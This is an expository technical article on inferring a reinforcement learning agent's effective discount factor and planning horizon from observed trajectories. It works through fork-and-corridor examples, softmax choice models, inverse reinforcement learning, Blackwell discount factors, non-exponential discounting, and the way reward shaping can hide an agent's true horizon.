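# Estimating a reinforcement learning agent's effective discount factor from its trajectories

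## Discount factors, planning horizons and what trajectories show

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Most reinforcement learning methods use a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Designers fix γ before training, but the trained agent's behaviour may fit another value better, and an outside observer may not know the original setting. Estimating the discount factor from behaviour means finding the γ that would explain a record of what the agent did.

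Estimating the discount factor helps us judge how far ahead a trained system's goals reach. A reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003 at γ = 0.9 and 0.90 at γ = 0.999. A plan that sacrifices reward now for a benefit 100 steps later is therefore nearly worthless to an agent with the lower γ but keeps most of its value for one with the higher γ, even if both pursue the same reward and behave alike on short tasks. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) gives the example of a patient with Type 2 diabetes who might want a treatment policy to push for tight glucose control before an important event and take a longer view at other times.

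### The decision process and its quantities

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule P(s′|s,a) giving the probability of each next state, a reward function r(s,a), and the discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next-state probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

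A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. Rewards are left out of the trajectory on purpose, since someone watching an agent usually sees where it went and what it did, and does not see the numbers inside its training code. The return from step t adds up the rewards from then on, each with its discount:

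Gₜ = r(sₜ,aₜ) + γ r(sₜ₊₁,aₜ₊₁) + γ² r(sₜ₊₂,aₜ₊₂) + …

Three further quantities rest on the return. Here E means an average over the randomness in the environment and in the policy.

- Value of a state: V^π(s) = E[G₀ | s₀ = s], the return to expect when starting from s and following π.
- Value of an action: Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)], the return to expect after taking a in s and following π from then on.
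- Advantage: A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s), how much better a is than the policy's average in s.

In the formula for Q, an action's value depends on its immediate reward and on the states it leads to, and γ sets how much those states count relative to the reward. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, the difference between their Q-values doesn't depend on γ, so choices between them give no information about γ, however many are observed.

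### How long is a horizon?

People usually convert γ into a number of steps, commonly in one of two ways. The first, 1/(1−γ), is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + … and the average length of a process that stops with probability 1−γ at each step. The second is the half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight.

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
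| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69.0 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 692.8 |

For γ near 1, the half-life is about 0.69 times 1/(1 − γ). Rewards beyond either horizon still carry weight. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) states the usual rule of thumb that an agent with γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account, though a reward at step 100 still has 37% of its weight. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the horizon more generally as the fewest steps that hold all but a share ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. Setting ε to one half gives the half-life, rounded up, and setting it to 0.01 gives 459 steps at γ = 0.99. An agent with γ = 0.99 can therefore have a horizon of 69, 100 or 459 steps, depending on the definition.

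The table also shows that γ is a poor scale for comparing horizons. Moving from 0.99 to 0.999 changes γ by less than one percent but multiplies the horizon by ten, while an equal shift at γ = 0.5 barely changes the horizon. A seemingly precise estimate of γ can therefore leave the number of steps in the horizon very uncertain.

### A fork and a corridor

A very small environment is enough to show how γ affects an agent's choice. The agent starts at a fork with two actions. One gives a reward of 1 immediately. The other leads into a corridor with no further choices and gives a reward of 2 after n more steps. The episode ends when the agent receives either reward.

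Taking the small reward is worth 1 and waiting is worth 2γ^n, so an agent that computes these values exactly and picks the larger one waits only if γ^n exceeds 1/2, which means the corridor is shorter than the half-life. This agent waits up to 6 steps at γ = 0.9, 13 at γ = 0.95, 68 at γ = 0.99 and 692 at γ = 0.999.

Both restrictions in the set-up rule out reasons other than discounting for taking the small reward. Because the corridor offers no choices, the agent's own later mistakes cannot lower the value of entering it. Because the episode ends when the agent receives a reward, time has no other use. If the agent returned to the fork after every reward, even one with almost no discounting would take the small reward whenever n exceeded 1, since it could collect several small rewards in the time one large reward takes. An observer who overlooked this would wrongly infer that the agent discounts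 heavily.

Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, describe two forks of the same general kind. In one, the agent chooses between 10 now and a delayed reward of 200, and the better branch changes once, between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.5. In the other, the better branch changes twice. The left branch pays 10, while the right pays 0, then 50, then −50, which makes it worth 50γ − 50γ². The right branch is better for γ between roughly 0.28 and 0.72 and worse outside that range, because a very short-sighted agent gives little weight to the 50 and a very far-sighted one counts the −50 almost in full. Choosing the left branch is therefore consistent with either a low or a high γ. In the corridor, by contrast, a willingness to wait longer always indicates a higher γ, at least for an exact planner facing known rewards.

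### Noisy choices and inverse reinforcement learning

Trained agents often mix their actions rather than always taking the best one. The usual model of this is the softmax policy:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ_b exp(Q(s,b)/α)

The sum runs over all actions b. When the temperature α is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when α is high, it chooses nearly at random. At the fork, the agent waits with probability 1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2γ^n)/α)). With γ = 0.95 and α = 0.1, it waits 99.6% of the time for a 5-step corridor, 57% for 13 steps, 44% for 14 and 6% for 20. Raising α to 0.5 flattens the curve, giving 75% at 5 steps and 36% at 20, but the probability still crosses one half between 13 and 14 steps.

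This formula has different origins in machine learning and economics. In machine learning, it comes from adding to the reward at every step a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. The softmax policy is then optimal, with Q including future bonuses as well as rewards. (The corridor offers no choices and so no bonuses, so the fork's values need no correction.) In economics, the same formula describes people who choose deterministically for reasons the observer only partly sees. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, contrasts the reinforcement learning agent, which randomises because it does not know its environment, with the economic agent, which seems to randomise because the observer does not know its tastes.

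Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from its behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell with introducing it in 2000 and show that economists had been studying nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

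What does a trajectory give the observer to work with? Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from simple counting. If the agent follows a softmax policy and can get from any state to any other, a long enough trajectory visits every state and tries every action there again and again. The observed frequencies then converge on the true policy and the true transition probabilities. Under the softmax model the policy in turn reveals differences in value:

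α log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

Direct observation can't separate the reward from the discount, because each Q-value combines them. At the fork, they appear only as the product 2γ^n. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes that γ is known and solves for the reward. Estimating γ instead requires an assumption about the reward, or richer data from which to recover both.

Cao and colleagues justify recovering an agent's reward on the grounds that a pattern that merely fits past behaviour may fail once the environment changes. The same reason applies to estimating γ. If an agent always takes the small reward in front of a 20-step corridor, the rule "takes the small reward" fits its log perfectly but gives no basis for predicting what the agent will do when someone shortens the corridor to five steps.

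### The training discount and the effective discount factor

The training discount is the γ used in the training algorithm. The effective discount factor is the γ that best accounts for the trained agent's choices, given a stated reward and a stated model of choice. The training discount may not reflect what the designers wanted, and the effective discount factor may differ from the training discount for reasons other than measurement noise.

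Economists, who write the discount factor as β, treat it as part of a person's preferences and try to discover it. In reinforcement learning, as Rawat notes, it is often a tuning parameter that the user chooses to make the computation behave well. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that practitioners commonly train deep networks with γ below 1 for stability, even when the objective is undiscounted. Samiei and colleagues trained simple agents to collect 40 rewards on a grid, using ten values of γ from 0.5 to 1. The best results came at γ = 0.938 when the rewards lay in tight clusters and at 0.969 when they were scattered. The goal was the same in both cases, and neither value measured how much the designers cared about later rewards.

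Training does not guarantee that the agent acts on the γ in the code, since limits of the learning process can shorten or lengthen the horizon it acts on. The effective discount factor summarises the agent's behaviour and need not correspond to any number inside the agent.

The estimate also always depends on assumptions. Suppose an agent waits in corridors of up to 13 steps and never in longer ones. An exact planner with γ = 0.95 behaves this way if the reward at the far end is 2, and so does one with γ = 0.9 if the agent values the far end at 4. The trajectories are identical, but the estimates of 1/(1−γ) differ by a factor of two.

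The assumed model of choice matters as much. An agent that plans with γ = 0.99 but looks only 13 steps ahead would also wait at most 13 steps, because a larger reward 14 steps away lies outside its search. An observer who assumed unlimited planning would report γ ≈ 0.95. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) nonetheless proves that no choice of γ, even with all rewards rescaled, reproduces the weights that a fixed-depth planner gives to future rewards, because those weights drop to zero at some delay and powers of γ never do.

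Using a single γ assumes that the agent discounts at a constant rate. Adding the same delay to both branches of the fork multiplies both values by the same amount, so an agent with a constant γ never changes which reward it prefers. People and animals sometimes do change their preference. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) uses the example of someone who takes $1 today over a slightly later $1.10 but prefers the $1.10 when both are a year off, and argues that a single discount factor can be too restrictive to describe such preferences. For an agent like that, the effective discount factor is only the best-fitting constant, and it can change with the delays in the data.

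### Three things called the "effective horizon"

The phrase "effective horizon" has at least three meanings in this literature. The most common is 1/(1−γ), which expresses γ as a number of steps. Chen and colleagues use the phrase in this sense.

In *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) use "effective horizon" for the horizon, or discount factor, that the observer's algorithm uses while learning a reward from an expert's demonstrations. The best value produces the policy closest to the expert's, judged by the expert's true reward and discount factor. It can be lower than the expert's own γ, because a shorter horizon can predict better when there are few demonstrations. They also call this quantity an "effective discount factor", but it differs from the one defined above because it is a setting of the estimator. Its best value can change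 with the amount of data even when the expert stays the same.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, measure something else again: how hard an environment is to learn. They analyse a simple algorithm that tries every sequence of k actions, finishes each with m random playouts, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. Their effective horizon is

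H = min over k of (k + log_|A| m_k)

where |A| is the number of actions and m_k is the smallest number of playouts that gives at least an even chance of finding the optimal policy. In an environment that lasts T steps, the algorithm needs T²|A|^H steps of experience. They ran PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on 155 deterministic environments, and it found an optimal policy in 95 of them. Across those 95, the resulting bounds had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the experience that PPO actually needed. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) carries the idea over to environments with chance in them.

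This third quantity, H, has no fixed relation to γ, which Laidlaw and colleagues set to 1 throughout. In one of their examples, every reward arrives at the end of the episode, but H is still small because random playouts reach distant rewards without any search. In the fork, an extreme case, a single playout down each branch gives that branch's exact reward, so H equals 1 however long the corridor is. An exact planner still needs a γ of about 0.999 to wait 692 steps for the larger reward.

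## Inferring the discount factor when the reward is known

The inference is easiest when the observer knows the reward, for instance from the training code, and assumes that the agent pursues it. (If the agent has come to pursue something else, the estimates below can be badly wrong.) Suppose the observer also knows the transition probabilities and takes the agent to be an exact planner. Then γ is the only unknown, and the observer can find it by trial:

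1. Choose a candidate γ and solve the decision problem. The solution gives the value Q(s,a) of every action, supposing the agent plays as well as possible afterwards.
2. Go through the trajectory. The candidate survives if the agent's action in every visited state had the highest value there, alone or tied.
3. Repeat with other candidates and keep all the survivors.

At the fork, the agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait n steps for a reward of 2. If it waits when n = 50, then γ^50 is at least 1/2, so γ is at least 0.986. If it also refuses to wait when n = 100, γ is at most 0.993. These bounds put 1/(1−γ) between about 73 and 145 steps.

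An observer who can build new corridors can narrow the bracket by bisection. Refusal at 70 steps would lower the upper end to 0.990. The process stops when the agent waits in one corridor but refuses another that is one step longer. If those lengths are 70 and 71, γ lies between 0.99015 and 0.99028. Further choices between 1 now and 2 later will not narrow this interval, but it is already narrow enough for most purposes.

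Outside such simple cases, the observer has to decide how many candidate values of γ to try. Feinberg and He (2026), in *Differential Properties of Objective and Value Functions for Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, restate a classical result showing that a finite number is enough when there are finitely many states and actions. In that case, a finite set of breakpoints divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, and the set of optimal policies is the same throughout each interval. This is because the values under a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations, so each state's value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. Two such ratios are either identical or equal at only finitely many points, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. The observer can therefore cover every possible γ by trying one value from inside each interval, plus the breakpoints themselves.

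Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, describe an older algorithm that finds the breakpoints by sweeping the whole range of γ, but it has no guaranteed running time and they know of no available implementation. Most observers would instead test a grid of candidates and accept that it may miss a narrow interval between breakpoints. Feinberg and He bound how fast the optimal values change with γ, so solving the problem at one candidate limits what the values can be at neighbouring ones. If the agent's action is worse than the best action by a wide enough margin at one candidate, the observer can reject its neighbours without solving the problem again.

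### Gaps in the set of surviving candidates

Samiei and colleagues describe a fork where going left pays 10 and going right pays 0, then 50, then −50. Halving can fail here because an agent that goes left may have any γ below about 0.276 or above about 0.724.

Suppose an observer searches for γ by repeatedly halving the range, assuming that the left branch is the impatient choice. At γ = 0.5 the model predicts right, so the observer discards everything above 0.5. At 0.25 the model predicts left, which matches the agent's choice, and further halving converges on an upper limit of 0.276. If the agent's true γ is 0.99, its horizon is 100 steps, but the observer has reported at most 1.4. A grid over the whole range would have found both regions of γ that match the choice.

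More gaps are possible. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that for any even number of thresholds, placed anywhere between 0 and 1, some environment with two policies has an optimal choice that flips at every threshold. Their construction offers a choice between a reward of 1 now and a chain of rewards whose discounted total is a polynomial in γ that crosses 1 at each threshold. For thresholds at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the chain's rewards are roughly 0.90, 1.04, −3.65, 5.21 and −2.60. An exact planner that takes the immediate 1 may have a γ in any of three separate intervals. However, between 0.2 and 0.8 the two options never differ in value by more than about 0.004, so a little randomness in the agent's choices would hide all the middle flips. In the fork with 50 and −50, the difference reaches 2.5, a quarter of the immediate reward, and is much easier to see.

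Reversals also occur in ordinary navigation. *Discovering User Types* (Ankile, Ham and colleagues, 2023) studies a grid called Wall world, where an agent can reach its goal by a short path through a wall that carries a penalty or by a longer path around it with no penalty. Suppose the wall gives a penalty of 1 after one step, the goal is worth 10, and the agent reaches it in four steps through the wall or eight around. Going through is worth −γ + 10γ⁴ and going around 10γ⁸, so going through is better only for γ between about 0.47 and 0.97. An agent with a lower γ goes around because the penalty is near and the goal is far, while an agent with a higher γ does so because four extra steps hardly reduce the goal's value.

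Ankile and colleagues plot such relationships as behaviour maps. Each point on a map represents a pair of traits, γ and the agent's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its actions having their intended effect. The colour at that point shows what an optimal agent with those traits does. They intend the maps for health apps, where a designer wants to know whether a patient skips physiotherapy because they give little weight to future benefits or because they doubt it will work. All the trait pairs in a region of one colour produce the same behaviour in that environment, so an observer cannot distinguish them from that behaviour.

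They group environments by how often behaviour switches along the edges of the map. In Big-Small world, a choice between a small near reward and a large distant one, behaviour switches once as γ rises. Three standard test problems (Chain, RiverSwim and a café-choice grid) and one version of a fourth, Gambler's Ruin, show the same pattern. In Wall world, behaviour switches twice. In Cliff world, where the short route runs beside a fatal drop, γ affects the choice only if the agent is unsure its moves will succeed. A fully confident agent takes the short route at every γ, so γ can't be inferred from its path. In their early experiments, maps with as many switches as Wall world's seemed rare. This suggests that behaviour usually has one threshold in γ, but the sample is eight small grids and chains that they picked by hand.

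The agent's confidence that it will receive the reward can also bias the estimate. Suppose an agent at the fork has γ = 0.99 but believes that each corridor step carries a 1% chance of losing the reward. It values waiting at 2(0.99 × 0.99)^n, almost exactly as an agent with γ = 0.98 would in a safe corridor. If the corridor is in fact safe and the observer assumes that the agent knows this, the observer will report a horizon of about 50 steps instead of 100. The observer therefore has to know what the agent expects its actions to do, as well as the reward.

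### Separating impatience from randomness

The survival test in step 2 has no tolerance for error. If an agent waits in a thousand 50-step corridors and once, by chance, takes the small reward in a 5-step one, no γ survives. For agents that mix their actions, the observer can assume a softmax policy instead. At the fork it gives

log-odds of waiting = (2γ^n − 1)/α

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of waiting divided by the probability of not waiting. One corridor length yields one number, and the equation has two unknowns. Suppose the agent's log-odds are 2.19 at n = 5, which means it waits 90% of the time. Any γ above 0.871 can produce this figure with a suitable temperature:

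| γ | α that fits n = 5 | Predicted log-odds at n = 10 | Predicted share waiting at n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.083 | −3.66 | 2.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 0.41 | 1.96 | 88% |

A patient agent with noisy choices and an impatient agent with precise ones look identical at 5 steps but very different at 10. If the agent's log-odds at n = 10 turn out to be 0.79, the observer can divide one equation by the other, so that α cancels:

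(2x − 1)/(2x² − 1) = 2.19/0.79, where x = γ⁵

This is a quadratic equation in x with one positive solution, x = 0.774, which gives γ = 0.95. Putting that back into either equation gives α = 0.25.

Log-odds estimated from real data have sampling error. If the observer sees 100 choices at each length, the standard error of γ in this example is about 0.006, and a range of one standard error either side of the estimate corresponds to a horizon of about 18 to 23 steps. When n = 0, both rewards are immediate and the log-odds are 1/α, so these choices measure the temperature independently of γ. At the length where the agent waits half the time, 2γ^n equals 1 at any temperature, which gives γ directly.

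In larger environments, the observer can apply the same idea by searching over pairs of γ and α. For each pair, the observer solves for Q, computes the probability that the softmax policy gives to each recorded action, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The pair with the highest total is the maximum-likelihood estimate, and pairs with totals close to it remain plausible. The observer usually has to solve for Q again when either γ or α changes, because Q includes later entropy bonuses whose size depends on α.

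γ can remain ambiguous even when the agent's choices are noisy. In the fork with 50 and −50, the right branch is worth 10.5 at both γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.7. Two agents with these discount factors and the same temperature choose right equally often, so even unlimited data from that fork could not distinguish the two values. A few choices at an ordinary corridor would be enough to tell them apart.

### When trajectories carry no information about γ

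A log can rule out a candidate γ only if the agent visits a state where that candidate predicts a different action from the other candidates. If the log contains no corridor longer than 5 steps and the agent always waits, every γ above 0.871 fits. More choices of the same kind would not narrow the estimate, but a wider range of delays could.

In some environments, no log of the agent's behavior would help identify γ, whatever the reward. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that in some environments the greedy policy, which always moves to the best next state, is optimal for every reward function and every γ. One example is an environment where the agent can jump from any state to any other in one step. If rewards depend only on the state, the agent goes to the most rewarding state and stays there, whatever its γ. The thesis also gives an exact condition for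 when the optimal policy in a deterministic environment can change with γ for some reward function, and the great majority of deterministic environments meet it. A more common problem is that the optimal policy doesn't change with γ under the particular reward, or that the particular trajectory doesn't show the change.

Inference is also limited when γ is close to 1, because the optimal policies stop changing above some value. Grand-Clément and Petrik call the lowest such value the Blackwell discount factor, after the mathematician David Blackwell, who proved in 1962 that some policy stays optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1. If the longest corridor at the fork has 100 steps, the Blackwell discount factor is 0.9931. An exact planner that waits there has a horizon of at least 145 steps, but we cannot tell from its choices whether the horizon is 200 steps or 200,000.

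Ties between optimal choices affect both the Blackwell discount factor and what can be inferred about γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik give an example with three options, worth 1, 6γ − 8γ² and (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first option is optimal for γ up to 1/4 and again from 1/2 upwards, but the third ties with it at γ = 3/4, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4 rather than 1/2. If an exact planner takes the third option even once, its γ must be 3/4. A planner that takes the first option could have almost any γ outside the gap from 1/4 to 1/2.

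Grand-Clément and Petrik derive an upper bound on the limit from the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the transition probabilities. The bound holds for every finite problem but is very loose. For a fork with a single corridor state, it is about 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, while the actual Blackwell discount factor is 0.5. Some problems do have a limit extremely close to 1, though. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) studies two-player games, of which Markov decision processes are the one-player case, and reviews constructions with n states in which the horizon at the limit grows like 2^(n/3). Behaviour in such an environment could in principle distinguish between enormous horizons. An observer who cares about long horizons should therefore calculate where the policies stop changing in the environment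 at hand rather than rely on a general formula.

Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, supply an experiment that shows how unevenly information about γ is spread. Their agents pay for noisy tests of a hidden state before committing to an answer. In the Diagnosis task there are four possible conditions and two kinds of test, each right 80% of the time and costing 1. A correct answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 50. In the Bandit task the agent inspects four options, one of which pays 10 and the others 1, and in the Tiger task it listens at two doors, where a wrong guess costs 100. One agent plans for reward alone. The other also values the information it expects from each test. The researchers ran both at four values of γ, for 500 episodes each, and recorded the average number of tests:

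| Task and agent | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.95 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, information-seeking | 5.82 | 6.08 | 9.88 | 9.74 |
| Diagnosis, reward only | 5.88 | 6.04 | 5.77 | 5.83 |
| Bandit, information-seeking | 2.06 | 2.06 | 4.95 | 5.22 |
| Bandit, reward only | 2.11 | 2.05 | 2.38 | 3.49 |
| Tiger, information-seeking | 4.10 | 4.26 | 4.38 | 4.21 |
| Tiger, reward only | 2.75 | 4.20 | 4.12 | 4.09 |

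An observer who knows that the agent seeks information, and sees it run ten tests per Diagnosis episode, can place γ above 0.95 but cannot tell 0.99 from 1. The reward-only agent runs about six tests at every setting, so watching it in Diagnosis reveals almost nothing about γ, and another 500 episodes would not help to tell 0.95 from 0.99. Its behaviour changes between 0.9 and 0.95 in the Tiger task, and mostly between 0.99 and 1 in the Bandit task. It therefore helps to choose tasks where the agent's behaviour changes within the range of γ that matters. Cooper and Velasquez say the information-seeking agent's jump in tests occurs because settling the answer takes many tests, and with heavy discounting the later ones add too little value for the agent to plan for them. The exact thresholds are specific to these agents, which search only two or three steps ahead in Diagnosis and Bandit, and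 would change with a deeper search.

### Estimating a whole discount curve

So far the weight on a reward t steps away has been γ^t. An observer can drop that assumption and estimate the weight at each delay, d(t), from points of indifference. If an agent at the fork stops being willing to wait for the large reward at some corridor length, the reward's discounted value at that length is about 1. The switch therefore happens where d(t) falls to about 1/2 if the large reward is 2, and to about 1/4 if it is 4.

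This gives a simple test of constant discounting. An agent with γ = 0.95 switches at 13.5 steps for a reward of 2 and at 27 for a reward of 4, because its discount weight halves every 13.5 steps. Many psychologists find that human choices are better described by a hyperbolic curve, d(t) = 1/(1 + kt), which falls quickly at first and then slowly. A hyperbolic agent that also switches at 13.5 steps for a reward of 2 switches at 40.5 for a reward of 4. A planner that looks only 13 steps ahead switches at the same length for both. Such cut-offs are worth including among the candidate models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* cites a large study of route choice in which a model with a ten-step horizon predicted people's routes at least as well as one with an infinite horizon.

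Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use indifference points to estimate the discount function d(t) in continuous-time sequential tasks. They interpret d(t) as the probability that the reward is still available at time t. A constant, known risk of losing the reward gives exponential discounting. If the risk is constant but the agent is unsure how large it is, averaging over the possibilities gives a hyperbolic curve, d(t) = 1/(1 + t/b)^a, with parameters a and b to estimate. As time passes without a loss, the agent concludes that the risk is probably low and becomes more patient.

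The data are the moments when an agent switches from one action to another, and the state at each one. The old action has the higher value just before the switch and the new one has the higher value just after, so the two values must be equal at the switch. For any candidate a and b, a neural network learns the value function that those parameters imply. The method then sums the squared differences in value between the two actions over all recorded switches. Parameters close to the truth should make this sum small. A second network learns how the values change with a and b, which shows the direction in which to adjust them.

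They tested this on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent with a steady income either spends it for immediate reward or invests it for later interest. In the other, the agent moves a point along a line with a small reward nearby on one side and a larger one further away on the other. They generated switch times from known parameters, added random timing errors, and evaluated the method on a grid of parameter pairs, 11 × 11 for the first task and 15 × 15 for the second. The sum of squares was low near the true pair, and most of the gradients pointed towards it.

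These results show that the method can work when its assumptions hold. The simulated agents followed exactly the model that the method assumes, and the researchers report the shape of the error over the grid but no accuracy figures for finished estimates. The observer must also know the environment's dynamics and the exact switch points, but a log of discrete steps gives those points only approximately. Minimising value differences has a further weakness. If both options give rewards only later, heavy enough discounting shrinks both values, and therefore their difference, to almost zero. The test tasks avoid this because spending gives an immediate reward and moving has an immediate penalty.

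Dropping exponential discounting also means that the discount curve alone no longer determines what the agent does. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, start from the known result that only exponential discounting keeps preferences from changing merely because time passes. In their example, an agent with d(t) = 1/(1 + t) can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy a benefit (30). Before buying or before exercising, it can instead go home (0). At the start, the full plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the agent prefers it to going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so it prefers to go home.

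Skalse and Abate define three kinds of agent that handle this conflict differently. A resolute agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys a membership and exercises. A naïve agent plans afresh at each step without foreseeing that it will change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees the change and goes home at once. Skalse and Abate prove that all three behave like an ordinary optimal agent when discounting is exponential, and that all three exist for any discount curve in environments where every episode ends within a fixed number of steps.

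An observer who ran the candidate procedure on these agents, assuming a constant γ, would get three different answers from the same discount curve. The resolute agent's choices fit any γ above about 0.59, and the sophisticated agent's fit any γ below that. The naïve agent's choices fit no γ, since buying a membership and then going home costs 1 and brings nothing. This empty set shows that the model is wrong somewhere. The resolute and sophisticated agents are more troublesome because each yields a reasonable-looking estimate with no sign of the error. Longer records with varied delays would help, and they should include the time as well as the state, because a resolute agent may act differently in the same state at different times.

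Skalse and Abate's main theorems cover the case where the observer infers the reward from behaviour. They study softmax versions of the three agents in environments where every episode ends and the actions affect the chance of reaching at least one non-terminal state. If two discount curves give different weights to a reward one step away, then for every reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour under the first curve but different behaviour under the second. Even with unlimited data, an observer who learns a reward from a hyperbolic agent may therefore learn one that gives the wrong policy for an exponential agent. The result also covers two exponential agents with different values of γ, so an observer who doesn't know the reward can't treat a mistake about the discount factor as separate from the problem of inferring the reward.

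## How unknown rewards and reward shaping hide the discount factor

An observer who knows the reward function can put upper and lower bounds on γ by watching the agent choose between sooner and later rewards. Often the observer does not know the reward function, or knows only the designers' original version and not the extra terms added for training.

In the fork example, the ambiguity from not knowing the size R of the larger reward is easy to remove. Choices at one corridor length reveal only the product Rγ^n, but for a softmax agent, choices at three or more lengths are usually enough to separate R, γ and the temperature α, as long as R stays the same. If the observer can't rule out rewards for passing through intermediate states, however, every γ fits the agent's behaviour, no matter how long the record is.

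### Why shaping leaves optimal behaviour unchanged

An agent that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal learns slowly, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for driving a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

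Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the kind of bonus that avoids such failures. The designer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that gives each state a number. On every step from s to s′, the agent then receives an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

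The +γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first of these terms shrinks to nothing as T grows. If the episode ends, the designer sets Φ to zero in the final state and the term disappears there. Either way,

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

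The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has already started in s₀. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change how the policies rank. The same sum applies from any later state, so V^π(s) and Q^π(s,a) both fall by Φ(s), and the advantage, which is their difference, doesn't change. In his lecture, Klassen derives these identities from the recursive equation for Q and notes that they hold for every policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. A softmax agent's choices don't change either, since they depend only on differences between Q-values in the same state.

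Ng and colleagues also proved that only this form of bonus leaves optimal behaviour unchanged for every environment and original reward.

By the theorem, if the designers shaped the reward with the same γ that the agent acts on, an observer who doesn't know about the shaping can still estimate γ correctly using the original reward. The shaping terms no longer cancel when the two discount factors differ.

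### Shaping that replaces foresight

In the extreme case, the agent doesn't look ahead at all. Let V* be the value function of the best policy at γ = 0.99, let Q* be the matching action values, and set Φ = V*. The shaped reward becomes

r(s,a) + γE[V*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

This is the advantage of each action under the best policy. It is zero for the best action in every state and negative for the others. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward, so it picks the best action, the same one a far-sighted planner would choose with the original reward. An agent with any other γ does the same, because always taking the best action gives a total of zero, and any other action gives a negative reward that later rewards, none of which is positive, cannot offset.

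At the fork with a 50-step corridor and a large reward of 2, the best policy at γ = 0.99 is to wait, and the fork's value is 2 × 0.99^50 = 1.21. After shaping, taking the small reward gives 1 − 1.21 = −0.21. Every step into and along the corridor gives 0, including the last, where the preceding state's potential of 2 is subtracted from the reward of 2. The agent waits because an immediate reward of 0 is better than one of −0.21.

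With a 100-step corridor, the fork's value is 1 because the planner would take the small reward. Shaping then changes the small reward to 0 and gives −0.27 for entering the corridor, so the agent refuses to wait. At every corridor length, an agent with no foresight makes the same choice as an exact planner with γ = 0.99, waiting for up to 68 steps but not for 69 or more. An observer who uses the original reward will therefore estimate a horizon of about 100 steps for an agent that considers only one.

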